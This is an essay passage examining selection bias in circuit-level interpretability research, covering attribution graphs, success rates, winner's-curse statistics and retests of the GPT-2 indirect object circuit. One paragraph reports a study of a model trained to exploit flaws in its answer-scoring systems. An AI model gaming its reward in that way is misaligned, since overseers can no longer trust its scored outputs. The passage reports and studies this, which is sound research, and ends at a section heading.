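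Casper calls the curve-detection circuit a great hypothesis and does not conclude that the circuits are imaginary. He says a later study by Cammarata and colleagues was thorough enough to leave little room for plausible doubt about how such neurons work. This kind of testing supports the claim that curve detectors exist, but it does not show how common similar circuits are among the network's other neurons.

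### Building and pruning an attribution graph

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, has published an unusually open account of how it selected its examples. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, present case studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that the company released in October 2024. They cover behaviours such as two-step factual recall, rhyming, arithmetic and refusing harmful requests. Their main tool is the attribution graph, which traces a single output on a single prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a companion paper, explain how to build one:

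1. **Train a replacement for the feed-forward layers.** A single neuron in these layers often responds to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore train a substitute, called a cross-layer transcoder, which approximates the layers' outputs using a large stock of features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to something a person can name, such as Texas. The substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token (a word or piece of a word).
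2. **Fit the replacement to one prompt.** The researchers run the original model on the prompt, record where its attention heads attend, and hold that pattern fixed. Wherever the substitute's output differs from the original, they add an error node to make up the difference. The adjusted copy then gives exactly the same output as the model on this prompt, but nobody can interpret the error nodes or trace what feeds into them.
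3. **Calculate the connections.** The connection from a feature s to a later feature t has the strength a × w, where a is the activity of s and w is the weight of all the direct routes from s to t. Because the attention pattern is fixed, the connections into a feature simply add up to its total input.
4. **Prune the graph.** Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the researchers keep only the nodes and connections that matter most for the output.
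5. **Group the features.** Someone reads examples of text that activate each remaining feature, labels it, and combines features with similar roles into a "supernode", which becomes one box in the published diagram.

Pruning needs a measure of influence that includes indirect routes. Ameisen and colleagues ignore the signs of the connections (or drop the negative ones) and rescale them so that those entering each node add up to 1. They then multiply the values along each path and add up all the paths. If half the input to the answer comes from a "say Austin" feature, and 40% of that feature's input comes from a "Texas" feature, this path gives "Texas" an influence of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. With the rescaled connections in a matrix M, whose powers contain the paths of each length, the total influence is:

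B = M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I

Here I is the identity matrix. To see what pruning costs, the researchers use a completeness score, which measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features instead of error nodes. Nodes that have been cut count as errors. They give these figures for a prompt that the model completes with an acronym:

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
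|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Ameisen and colleagues can generally cut the number of nodes by a factor of ten while reducing completeness by only about 20%. But the diagrams in the papers are much simpler than the pruned graphs, because the researchers also leave out parts they consider necessary but "boring". In an addition problem, for example, many features indicate only that the text is about mathematics. The researchers deliberately do not measure how much of the model's behaviour the remaining boxes would reproduce, whereas Wang and colleagues gave a faithfulness figure for their 26 heads, so a reader could see how much the circuit missed.

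### Testing the graph on the original model

An attribution graph describes an approximate copy of the model, which may use different mechanisms from the model itself. Ameisen and colleagues tested a copy of a smaller, 18-layer research model without the adjustments for a particular prompt. The copy chose the same next token as the original in only about half of the test cases, which excluded tokens that the original got wrong or predicted with high confidence. The researchers therefore treat each graph as a source of hypotheses, which they test by changing features in the original model.

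For example, the graph for the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" contains a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and a direct connection from Dallas to Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became less active and the model named other state capitals. They then suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features found with a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". The second result is hard to explain unless the model uses something like an intermediate state when it answers this prompt.

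Researchers have some choice in how they run the tests. For the acronym example, Ameisen and colleagues intervened over a range of layers, and for each group of features they ended the range at whichever layer suppressed the answer most. This is a reasonable way to test whether the features can affect the answer, but the reported effect is the largest of several and probably somewhat inflated. The technique also guarantees some agreement between graph and experiment, because it forces features before the end of the range to change as the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge this and put most weight on changes in the model's output, which the technique does not fix in advance.

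Some of the tests failed. According to one graph, "unknown name" features contribute to the model declining to answer questions about people it doesn't recognise. Activating them in a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan should have made the model decline, but it still didn't. Many interventions in that case study also needed feature activations far outside the normal range, which Lindsey and colleagues take as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism. They report that failed tests were uncommon across the case studies.

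### Success on about a quarter of the prompts

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say the examples in the paper are success cases and "undoubtedly a biased sample shaped by the limitations of our tools". Few circuit papers give a success rate, but this rate is hard to use because Lindsey and colleagues do not say how many prompts they tried, how they chose them, or what counted as satisfying. They also describe the rate as difficult to quantify precisely. It applies to prompts that researchers thought worth trying, so it could be quite different for prompts chosen at random from ordinary use.

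A success rate of one in four also makes it fairly easy to find a good example of almost any behaviour. If each prompt independently has a 25% chance of success, someone who tries four has a 68% chance of at least one success, and someone who tries ten has a 94% chance. In practice, prompts for the same behaviour tend to succeed or fail together, so these probabilities are too high. But a paper could still contain a clear graph for each behaviour even if most of the graphs for each one were unclear.

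The rhyming study found features for planned words in about half of the poems investigated. In one poem, Claude 3.5 Haiku followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break, before the model began the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the model write a line that ended naturally in "habit".

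The method found a plan in about half of the poems, but the share in which the model planned its rhymes may be different. Lindsey and colleagues give two possible reasons why the method found no plan in the others: the model may not have planned, or the substitute may lack a feature for the planned word. If the model plans in a share q of the poems and the method detects a plan in a share d of those, then q × d is about 0.5. Without false detections, the model could be planning in anything from half of these poems to all of them. Estimating q and d separately would require a set of poems in which the researchers already knew whether the model had planned, and nobody knows that in advance for a model like this.

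The limitations section of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* lists six situations in which the method gives no insight:

- The reasoning extends over sentences or paragraphs, so no single output token is the important one. Each graph explains only one token.
- The prompt is long. The researchers had not scaled the method beyond about a hundred tokens, and longer prompts can also produce more complicated graphs.
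- The model needs many internal steps. The method loses information at each step, and the errors accumulate.
- The prompt contains obscure names or disguised language for which the substitute has not learned features, so error nodes dominate the graph.
- The question is why the model did not do something, such as refuse a harmful request. The graphs do not normally show inactive features.
- The answer copies a word from earlier in the prompt. The graph then shows little more than an arrow from the word to itself.

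The successes differ systematically from the failures. They are mostly short prompts with a decisive next word and familiar subject matter. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that they concentrated on prompts simple enough to avoid the worst problems with error nodes. Assuming that long chains of reasoning work like the Dallas example, only with more steps, means extrapolating to cases where the method usually fails.

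Small choices of wording and model also helped to produce clear examples. Ameisen and colleagues put "calc:" before their addition problems because their 18-layer model did much better with it. They showed the addition results from Claude 3.5 Haiku instead because the patterns were clearer, although they say the smaller model had the same structure and provide a comparison. Such choices make a paper easier to follow, but they also make the published example tidier than the average successful one.

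### Later work on attention

The trouble with copied words comes from holding the attention pattern fixed. A graph built this way can show that information moved from one word to another, but not why the model attended to the earlier word. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues addressed this gap in another Anthropic paper, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (July 2025). They write that the missing information had made attribution graphs useless for many prompts.

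Their method uses the score that an attention head calculates for each pair of positions. The head combines a "query" from the position that would receive information with a "key" from the position that would supply it. If features describe the activity at both positions, the score splits into a sum of contributions from pairs of features, plus terms for errors and constants. Researchers can then see which pairs made the score high. They also calculate how much each head contributed to each connection in the graph.

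One prompt used by Kamath and colleagues mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". The model continues with "Sally". The original graph explained this with a direct arrow from "Sally" to "Sally". The new analysis finds attention heads that attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues steered down the feature for an aunt's or uncle's name in the keys of 3 to 10% of the heads, the model stopped copying and produced generic names for an aunt.

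They also returned to a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The old graph showed that the model attended to option B, but not how it identified B as correct. The new one shows heads that attend more to positions where a "correct answer" feature is active, and moving this feature to another option changed the model's answer.

These results remove an obstacle for one group of prompts, but they don't provide a new success rate. Kamath and colleagues describe the case studies as first attempts and partly rework prompts from the earlier papers that they already knew were affected by the missing information. The new method also doesn't automatically explain why a head ignored other positions. Its account of the feed-forward layers is no longer linear, so those connections may be harder to interpret or may apply only to the prompt at hand.

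### Projects that nobody wrote up

Lindsey and colleagues mention "many other cases" in which they could not satisfactorily describe the mechanism. These failures occurred within a project that led to a paper, and most of the unreported animals in Utrecht were also used in such projects. We cannot infer from the remark how often a group completes a circuit study and publishes nothing.

Researchers probably leave some circuit studies unpublished, since a tangled graph makes an unappealing paper. But without a list of the studies researchers have started, nobody can calculate a publication rate like the 60% found in Utrecht. Unpublished circuit studies may be common, or most failures may occur early enough that researchers move on to another prompt.

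### Existence proofs and the microscope

Lindsey and colleagues defend their selection by limiting their claims. They offer the examples as existence proofs and say they cannot guarantee that the same mechanisms operate elsewhere. This is a good answer to the charge of cherry-picking, because one good case is enough to show that a mechanism exists.

They also say they tried to run their validation experiments only after choosing the case studies. Otherwise, the winner's curse could have inflated the effects they report. They fixed the feature labels and groups before measuring the effects, so they could not relabel or regroup features to fit the data. Even with these precautions, they still had some freedom to choose the strength of an intervention and which results to display.

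They defend their approach more broadly by comparing their tools with the microscope, which people judge by the discoveries it makes possible, and they argue that biology needed a period of descriptive work before it had the right concepts. They leave systematic evaluation to the companion paper. A microscope that gives a clear image of one specimen in four is still useful if its user can tell a clear image from an artefact. For attribution graphs, telling the two apart depends on the interventions.

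The analogy works less well when the aim is to show that a model has no dangerous mechanism. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has one, and her method would detect it a quarter of the time and never raises a false alarm. If she finds nothing, the probability falls only to 0.375/0.875, or about 43%. Lindsey and colleagues likewise write that failing to find problems would provide only very modest evidence of safety, because there is a significant chance that the method missed them.

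They also say in their defence that the results surprised them. They began the poetry analysis expecting the model to improvise its rhymes, and did not suspect planning until they saw the features. This makes it less likely that they looked for a case to fit a theory they favoured. However, they had a clear guess about the result before they began studying whether the model's written reasoning matched its internal steps. They acknowledge that they did not formally preregister their hypotheses or make a blinded comparison, and they call their claim to have found unexpected mechanisms a subjective judgement.

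In one case study, Lindsey and colleagues went beyond a few examples. They examined a version of the model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the systems that score its answers. A feature that represents these flaws was active in all 100 short conversations tested, but in only one of the same texts without the conversation format. Five related features were active in 19% to 100% of the conversations. These figures describe how often the features are active, not how often they affect what the model writes. Still, they show that the researchers could measure a rate on a defined set of texts when their question required it.

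### From the paper to the retellings

Lindsey and colleagues write in the paper's limitations section that their results are "only claims about specific examples". They are less careful in the introduction, where they write that Claude 3.5 Haiku "routinely uses multiple intermediate reasoning steps" internally and that its computations generalise across different contexts. "Routinely" is a claim about prevalence, which a selected sample cannot support. The general note about the sample and the one-in-four success rate appear a little later in the introduction.

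Readers who learned about the work from the news could easily miss these qualifications. DeepLearning.AI, an education company, covered both papers under the headline *Ordinary LLMs [large language models] Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*. The article explains that the researchers studied Claude 3.5 Haiku's responses to specific prompts, and its summary says that such models "may" think more deliberately than people had understood. But the headline generalizes from selected examples in one company's model to ordinary language models as a whole.

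In a short blog post, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, the programmer Willison (2025) is more cautious than Lindsey and colleagues. He describes the finding that the same prompt in three languages uses similar circuits as "hinting at" an intriguing level of generalization, while they say in their discussion that the model "employs remarkably general abstractions".

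## Whether selection in interpretability is the same kind of bias

The charge of cherry-picking against circuit research is an argument about what readers can infer from published examples. It has four premises:

1. Researchers publish circuit examples because the analysis succeeded.
2. Success depends on traits, such as simplicity, that other behaviours and prompts may lack.
3. Readers mostly cannot see the failed attempts.
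4. Readers extend what they learn from the examples to cases that nobody has examined.

If all four are true, readers will overestimate how many of a network's behaviours work the way the examples do, or how often the method would succeed on a new behaviour.

Much of this also applies to the experiments on stroke drugs, but their successes have a different cause. A small experiment on a weak drug reaches significance partly through luck, which doesn't carry over to a repeat. A circuit analysis that succeeded because the task was simple will succeed again when repeated, because the task is still simple. Repeating published work can therefore expose the bias in animal research, but researchers need to test new cases to expose the bias described here in circuit analysis.

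### How well the premises hold

Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their examples are successes. In *High-Dimensional Statistics*, a review by twelve statisticians, Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026) express a similar worry about interpretability as a whole. They write that many findings come from small sets of examples or qualitative assessments, which raises concerns about cherry-picking, but they don't estimate how many findings this affects.

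Some studies avoid this selection. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered known circuits at random to create alternatives and kept all of them, regardless of how they performed. But four of their fourteen tasks, including indirect object identification, were available only because someone had already found a circuit for them. A benchmark made from earlier successes is still affected by how those successes were selected, however carefully researchers use it.

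There is good evidence that attribution graphs work better on simple behaviours, since they tend to fail on long prompts and long chains of reasoning. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fifth of a network's behaviours are simple, and that analysis succeeds on 80% of these but only 10% of the rest. Out of 100 behaviours, it will succeed on 16 simple ones and 8 complicated ones. Two-thirds of the published circuits will then describe simple behaviours, although four-fifths of the network's behaviours are complicated.

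Selection by the method can also make a mechanism look rarer than it is. Lindsey and colleagues say the amount of generalization they find is a lower bound, because their method may represent one mechanism with different features on different prompts, which would hide what the prompts have in common.

Failed attempts can take so little time that they easily go unrecorded. According to Lindsey and colleagues, when a graph works, a trained person can spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within an hour or two. Someone who sees nothing after an afternoon can try another prompt. Some minor results do become public. In *Circuits Updates* (2024), Anthropic's interpretability team shared points it was "unlikely to ever write a paper about" and asked readers to treat them like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. But the team chose what to share, so the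 updates aren't a record of everything it tried.

There seems to be no published count of circuit studies that researchers completed or abandoned without publishing. Medicine has a partial solution in trial registries. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) points out that these registries let researchers find a field's actual success rate and compare it with the proportion of positive results in print.

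The evidence that readers overgeneralize is anecdotal. One news headline about "ordinary" language models overgeneralized, but that doesn't show what most readers believe. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe a related problem, that researchers tend to assume a behaviour is organised at whatever level their method gave promising results, such as single neurons or circuits. Tidy diagrams may encourage this. Lindsey and colleagues say their most consistent finding was the massive complexity behind even simple responses, which someone who saw only the diagrams might not guess.

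Generalizing from an example can also be correct. Hu and colleagues cite work in which the algorithms that circuits carry out stayed relatively consistent across training, tasks and model sizes, even when the components changed. Conclusions drawn from showcase examples may therefore be true, but the examples alone can't justify them.

### Ten successes and an unknown number of attempts

Ten published successes from a group that kept trying until it had ten are compatible with any success rate p above zero. What varies with p is the number of attempts, which would average 10/p:

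| Success rate | Average attempts for ten successes | Work at two hours per attempt | Work at three months per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 11 | 22 hours | 2.8 years |
| 50% | 20 | 40 hours | 5 years |
| 25% | 40 | 80 hours | 10 years |
| 5% | 200 | 400 hours | 50 years |
| 1% | 1,000 | 2,000 hours | 250 years |

At the one-in-four rate that Lindsey and colleagues give for their prompts, ten successes imply about 40 attempts. Chance would typically put the actual number between about 30 and 50. If a group reported that it had set out to try exactly 40 prompts and succeeded on ten, readers could estimate p at 25%, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 41%. (This assumes that the attempts were independent, and the estimate would apply only to prompts chosen in the same way.)

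The time an attempt takes gives readers a little information about the success rate, p. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a critical commentary, describes one circuit analysis of a 70-billion-parameter model as an intensive effort that took months. If every attempt took three months, a 1% success rate would mean 250 years of work for ten published circuits, which is hard to believe of a field that Anthropic still called small in 2024. But researchers may abandon most failures within days, and even if they don't, readers can't use the time per attempt to tell a success rate of 30% from one of 90%. For attribution graphs, it rules out almost no success rates, since 1,000 attempts at two hours each would take one person about a year.

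A list of failures has the same problem. The AI Frontiers commentary lists five disappointing lines of work, including feature visualizations and a method for splitting a model's activity into features, and concludes that the returns from interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent". *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025), a discussion paper that defends the field, names several cases in which interpretability led to better models and says one could make a very long list. Both lists could be accurate, but neither gives the number of projects it was drawn from, so they can't show how often interpretability research succeeds.

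### The best of twenty circuits

The winner's curse does carry over to circuit research when researchers choose a circuit by its score. Say an automated search produces 20 candidates that all have a true faithfulness of 0.70, and the researchers score each one on a batch of prompts with a standard error of 0.05. The largest of 20 independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 1.87, so the best score will average:

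0.70 + 1.87 × 0.05 ≈ 0.79

On fresh prompts, the winner's score will fall back to 0.70 on average, because it beat the others only by luck. The best score would average 0.76 with five candidates and 0.83 with a hundred. Using four times as many prompts halves the standard error, and the best of 20 would then average about 0.75. The best score is also less inflated if all the candidates run on the same prompts, because an easy batch then raises every score instead of just one circuit's.

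In a real search, some candidates will be better than others. If their true values also vary around 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest-scoring of 20 candidates will score about 0.83 and have a true faithfulness of about 0.77, so about half of its lead over the average is real.

Unlike the file drawer in animal research, this selection can happen within a single project, even if the group publishes everything it does. Asiaee (2026) warns in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* that ordinary confidence intervals are too optimistic when researchers scan many circuits and report the best one. In the example with 20 equal candidates, the winner's 95% interval would lie entirely above the true value in about 40% of searches, instead of the intended 2.5%. Asiaee's simplest suggested correction is to divide the permitted error by the number of candidates. Each of the 20 intervals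 would then need 99.75% confidence, making it about 1.5 times as wide.

Picking the best-scoring circuit can inflate its score by a negligible amount when there are enough prompts. Asiaee tested five circuits of 3 to 13 heads for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. Each circuit's score was the share of normal behaviour restored by patching its clean activations into a corrupted run. After 2,000 runs, the five circuits scored between 0.959 and 0.972, and the narrower of two types of interval had a margin of about 0.005. Picking the best of 20 circuits measured this precisely would inflate its score by half a percentage point at most.

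Fresh data removes the winner's curse only if it measures the true outcome. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show that when analysts predict a decision rule's benefits with a model fitted to past data, large false benefits can appear even if the analysts split their sample and treatments in the past data were randomly assigned. Circuit researchers are usually better off because they can run the real network on new prompts. But a researcher who tested an attribution graph only on the approximate copy of the model would face a similar problem, since any error in the copy would affect the results on both old and new prompts.

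A circuit can also score well because it suits the conditions of the test. Testing a circuit by replacing the activity outside it gives its components inputs they wouldn't get in the intact network. Geng and colleagues compared circuits that four automated methods had found for four tasks in pretrained language models. Each pair contained equally large circuits for the same task. They measured each circuit's faithfulness by how closely its output probabilities matched the full model's on 100 prompts. On 100 other prompts, they counted how often the circuit gave the same answer as the model (or, for one task, a correct answer). In 13.2 to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score did worse on answers.

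Chance probably explains some of these reversals, because with 100 test prompts a single answer can decide which of two closely scored circuits ranks higher. The two measures also differ, since a small change in probability can flip an answer while a larger one does not. But Geng and colleagues selected 100 persistent reversals and restored some of the intact model's signals, which corrected the ranking in 96 of them. The altered conditions therefore contributed to the errors, at least in the selected cases. Testing more prompts under the same conditions would not remove an advantage those conditions create, so a circuit could keep its high score on new data and still be the wrong choice.

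### Exact reruns, more prompts and no threshold

Circuit researchers can repeat an experiment exactly because, as Asiaee notes, a fixed prompt and intervention always produce the same activations and output. The Brazilian laboratories, by contrast, rarely followed the agreed protocol exactly. Potts argues that because neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, they should be a good deal easier to understand than biological ones. Anyone can download GPT-2 small and check the 26-head circuit, but outsiders can't do this with Claude 3.5 Haiku because Anthropic has not released its weights. Even an exact rerun only confirms the published case and gives no information about the cases that the researchers left out.

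More prompts are also much cheaper than more animals. For a score between 0 and 1, Asiaee gives a formula for the number of runs n needed to keep the error below ε with probability 1 − δ, if the researchers fix n in advance:

n ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²)

With 95% confidence, a margin of 0.05 requires 738 runs and a margin of 0.01 requires about 18,450. The stroke experiments that Sena and colleagues reviewed used about as many animals in total, but a template can generate that many sentences with almost no effort. The formula also assumes the worst case. In Asiaee's experiments, intervals that adapt to the variation in the scores needed 10 to 30 times fewer runs.

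Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a finite sample of prompts and write that researchers seldom report its uncertainty. They also found that a connection's importance varies a lot between prompts for the same task, even when they calculate it exactly for each prompt. Using more prompts makes the average more precise without reducing this variation.

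Many circuit papers don't use a significance threshold either. A faithfulness of 0.87 is neither significant nor insignificant, so there is no fixed threshold that only lucky results can pass. Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2024), in *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science*, show how such a threshold could bias published results in another area of machine learning. In studies that use brain scans to detect Alzheimer's disease or schizophrenia, reported accuracy falls as the sample grows, although more data should normally make a classifier better. Saidi et al. attribute this to two problems that shrink as samples grow: overfitting, which means that a classifier has learned quirks of the data used to evaluate it, and the winner's curse that arises when research teams publish only accuracies above a threshold.

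After correcting for both problems, Saidi and colleagues estimate that accuracy with unlimited data would be 73% for schizophrenia and 87% for autism. A later study of 1,100 people reported 80% for schizophrenia, within their confidence interval of 70 to 81%. For autism, a study of 1,026 people reported 75%, below their interval of 80 to 93%, so the correction may have been too small.

Reviewers of circuit papers may still prefer high faithfulness scores, which would have a similar but weaker effect. This effect would be hard to detect without standard errors and a common scale, because Egger regression and trim-and-fill need both to compare effect sizes across studies. Circuit research may therefore have less inflation from significance testing than animal research, but also fewer ways to measure any inflation.

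### Size and scope

Selection in animal research mainly led readers to overestimate the size of effects. In circuit research, the larger risk is that readers overestimate the scope of a finding, such as by taking the indirect object circuit as typical of what GPT-2 small does. Both problems occur in both fields, though. Stroke researchers also overestimated scope when they generalized from young, healthy animals to elderly patients, and showing only the best of twenty circuit examples inflates the apparent size of an effect.

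Adding prompts does little to solve a problem of scope. Suppose researchers want to know the average effect of a mechanism across a population of networks. They study m randomly chosen networks with n prompts each. If the effect varies between networks with standard deviation σ₁, and between prompts within a network with standard deviation σ₂, the standard error of their estimate is:

SE = √(σ₁²/m + σ₂²/(m × n))

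If the standard deviation is 0.1 between networks (σ₁) and 0.5 between prompts (σ₂), testing one network on 100 prompts gives a standard error of 0.11. Raising the number of prompts to 10,000 lowers it only to 0.10, while testing ten networks on ten prompts each lowers it to 0.06 with only 100 prompts in total. With one network, researchers also can't estimate σ₁, so they can't tell how uncertain their conclusion about other networks is. Similarly, testing more rats in one laboratory doesn't show how much results vary between laboratories.

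### The case for qualitative research

Some interpretability researchers think that these statistical standards suit a more mature science. In *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, Olah and Jermyn (2024) argue that confirmatory tests work well when a field has a small number of plausible hypotheses to compare, but that interpretability researchers don't yet know which hypotheses to consider. They give the example of a 19th-century physicist trying to explain the sun's energy, whose hypotheses would not have included nuclear physics. Such a physicist would need rich observations more than a precise test of the wrong hypotheses.

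They also distrust single numbers, because a group can measure a metric carefully and report error bars even though the metric doesn't track the property that anyone cares about. In their own team's work on dictionary learning, a way to break a model's activity down into features, summary statistics for one variant looked promising until the researchers inspected the features and found the statistics misleading. The reversals that Geng and colleagues found support this concern, since researchers who relied on the faithfulness score would sometimes have picked the circuit that reproduced the model's answers less well.

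Olah and Jermyn propose replacing significance tests with a search for a "signal of structure", a pattern so detailed that it can't be noise or an artefact of the instrument. Their main example is Robert Hooke's drawing of cells under a microscope. They argue that the drawing would still show something real even if Hooke had looked at hundreds of uninteresting things and not reported them. They think the weights between curve detectors in an image network also have this kind of structure.

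This is a good answer to the worry about chance, and it can be put statistically. If noise would produce a pattern like Hooke's once in a billion observations, then searching through a million specimens leaves only a 0.1% chance of a false discovery. However, it is hard to know how improbable a pattern is. Nobody has to calculate this for a drawing of cells, but the answer is less clear for a diagram from a pruned attribution graph, because a person chose the labels and groups, and some of the diagram's order may come from those choices.

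Olah and Jermyn acknowledge that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself" with qualitative research. They mention saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network. Some saliency maps look highly structured mainly because the image is. The AI Frontiers commentary cites a 2020 paper in which such maps barely changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values.

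Potts also wants interpretability to stay creative and chaotic, with wild exploratory experiments alongside careful theory. But he asks researchers to analyse problems that matter, not only toy problems meant to show how a method works. If they did, published cases would be selected less for their simplicity, and researchers could still explore.

Olah and Jermyn's defence, even if correct, supports only claims that a pattern exists, not claims about how common it is. Hooke's drawing of cork, published in 1665, established that cork has cells. Matthias Schleiden and Theodor Schwann proposed the theory that all plants and animals consist of cells in the late 1830s, after microscopists had examined many other tissues.

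## What happened when known circuits were tested on new prompts and data

Circuit researchers can test a published finding on prompts, texts or networks that the original study did not use.

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues showed that the apparent meaning of a neuron in BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, could change with the dataset. Researchers often label a neuron by reading the texts that activate it most, so the label depends on which texts they search. Suppose a neuron responds to both dates and song titles. Its ten strongest responses might all be to dates in a collection of court records, but to song titles in a collection of music reviews. A researcher who kept reading court records would grow more confident in the mistaken belief that the neuron responds only to dates.

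### The indirect object circuit on sentences that should defeat it

The indirect object circuit supposedly finds the names in a sentence, discards the one that occurs twice and outputs the other. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, wrote sentences for which this procedure gives no answer or the wrong one. One version inserts "Mary was happy" into the usual sentence about John and Mary at the store, before John gives the drink away. Both names then occur twice, so the procedure would discard both. Another version also adds "Mary sat on a bench". "Mary" then occurs three times, and a procedure that discards the most frequent name would wrongly answer "John".

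They ran GPT-2 small and the 26-head circuit on 200 sentences of each type and measured how far the logit of the correct name exceeded that of the other name:

| Sentences | Full model | Circuit | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original format | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Both names twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Correct name three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

On newly generated sentences in the original format, the circuit reached 90% of the model's score, slightly more than the 87% that Wang and colleagues reported. This result shows no sign of the shrinkage common when laboratories repeat animal experiments.

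On the new formats, the model does worse but still favors the right name, with odds of about 8 to 1 when both names occur twice. The circuit hardly does worse at all, so it outperforms the model it is supposed to explain. A faithful circuit should get worse when the model does, so checking only the circuit's answers would miss this failure.

Nainani and colleagues traced the circuit's advantage to the way researchers test circuits, and named the effect S2 Hacking, after the second mention of the subject (here, the second "John"). The test replaces everything outside the circuit with average values. In the original sentences, only the subject occurs twice, so Wang and colleagues kept only the connections from its second mention to the Duplicate Token Heads. In the new sentences, "Mary" also occurs twice, but the test has cut the connections needed to detect this. The circuit can detect only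 "John" as a duplicate, so the S-Inhibition Heads turn attention away from "John" and the circuit outputs "Mary". In the full model, one of the S-Inhibition Heads divides its attention about equally between the second "John" and the second "Mary". S2 Hacking therefore happens only in the isolated circuit and does not explain how GPT-2 small completes the sentence.

To find out how the full model does it, Nainani and colleagues repeated the original search on the new sentences. They found the same 26 heads, and no others with a large effect. The new circuits keep all 110 connections of the original circuit and add ten for the second "Mary" and another ten for the third. They reach 77% and 78% of the model's score, so they leave more unexplained than the original circuit does on the original sentences.

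The list of heads therefore held up well, but the three-step procedure did not. If the model registers both names as duplicates, something else must determine which one it picks. Nainani and colleagues explain this only partly. One head attends mostly to whichever name came first, and the model does better when that name is correct.

Other retests of this circuit had mixed results, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of them. Tigges and colleagues tracked the circuit through training in different sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, and found that its algorithm stayed stable even as individual components changed. But uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found that the circuit can fail systematically on harmless-looking inputs, and Franco and colleagues found that different sentence templates produce systematically different circuits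 in the same model.

### Different connections, same computation

A different circuit found on new prompts isn't necessarily a different mechanism. Makou and colleagues tested this by keeping the task the same and changing only how common the words were. Each prompt contains five unrelated words, a target word, ten more unrelated words, and then the first five again. The model has to continue with the target, and this procedure doesn't depend on how rare the words are.

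They sorted words into four bands by frequency in the models' training text and added a control condition with words from all four. For each condition, they ran an automated search three times in each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits. The search tests connections one by one and deletes those whose removal barely changes the output.

The circuits at first looked specialised. In four of the five models, those for rarer words were larger. Circuits from the same band also overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared 38.5% of the connections that appeared in either, compared with 36.6% for different bands. Rerunning the search on new words from the same band replaced more than two-fifths of the circuit.

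Makou and colleagues then checked whether the connections found for only one band did anything special for that band. They added these connections to a core that appeared in all five conditions. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on the band where the search had found them and 73 on the others. They also transplanted internal activity between prompts with words from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the transplanted activity at least 94% of the time. They call this mismatch between the circuits' structure and their function "phantom specialization".

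Redundancy can explain this. Suppose, with invented figures, that a task needs ten connections that nothing can replace, plus one connection from each of ten interchangeable pairs. The search can delete either connection in a pair without harm, but not both, and small chance differences determine which one remains. Every circuit will then have 20 connections. Two circuits will typically share 15 of the 25 connections that appear in either, an overlap of only 60%, although the network works in exactly the same way each time.

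One result fits this account less well. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words were 92% accurate on more common words, but circuits found with more common words were only 72% accurate on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, because the rarer-word circuits were larger and contained most of the connections in the smaller ones. Results from a second task, subject–verb agreement, support this explanation. In that task, circuits for rarer words were not systematically larger, and the imbalance was reversed in four of the five models.

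Makou and colleagues trained small networks to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. In six of these networks, they confirmed that the rules used different components, and their tests detected the difference. But the tests could miss an advantage smaller than about one to three percentage points, and did not cover individual word positions or features within a component.

A researcher who repeats a circuit search on new prompts and gets a different list of parts should repeat the search on the original prompts, to see how much the list changes anyway, and run each circuit on the other's prompts before calling the original a failure. If both circuits work on both sets of prompts, the mechanism may well be the same. But that also weakens the original claim, because the published list is then only one of several that would have worked. Connections that recur across searches are better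 evidence. In the four larger Pythia models, connections found in at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy.

### A dispute over how small networks combine rearrangements

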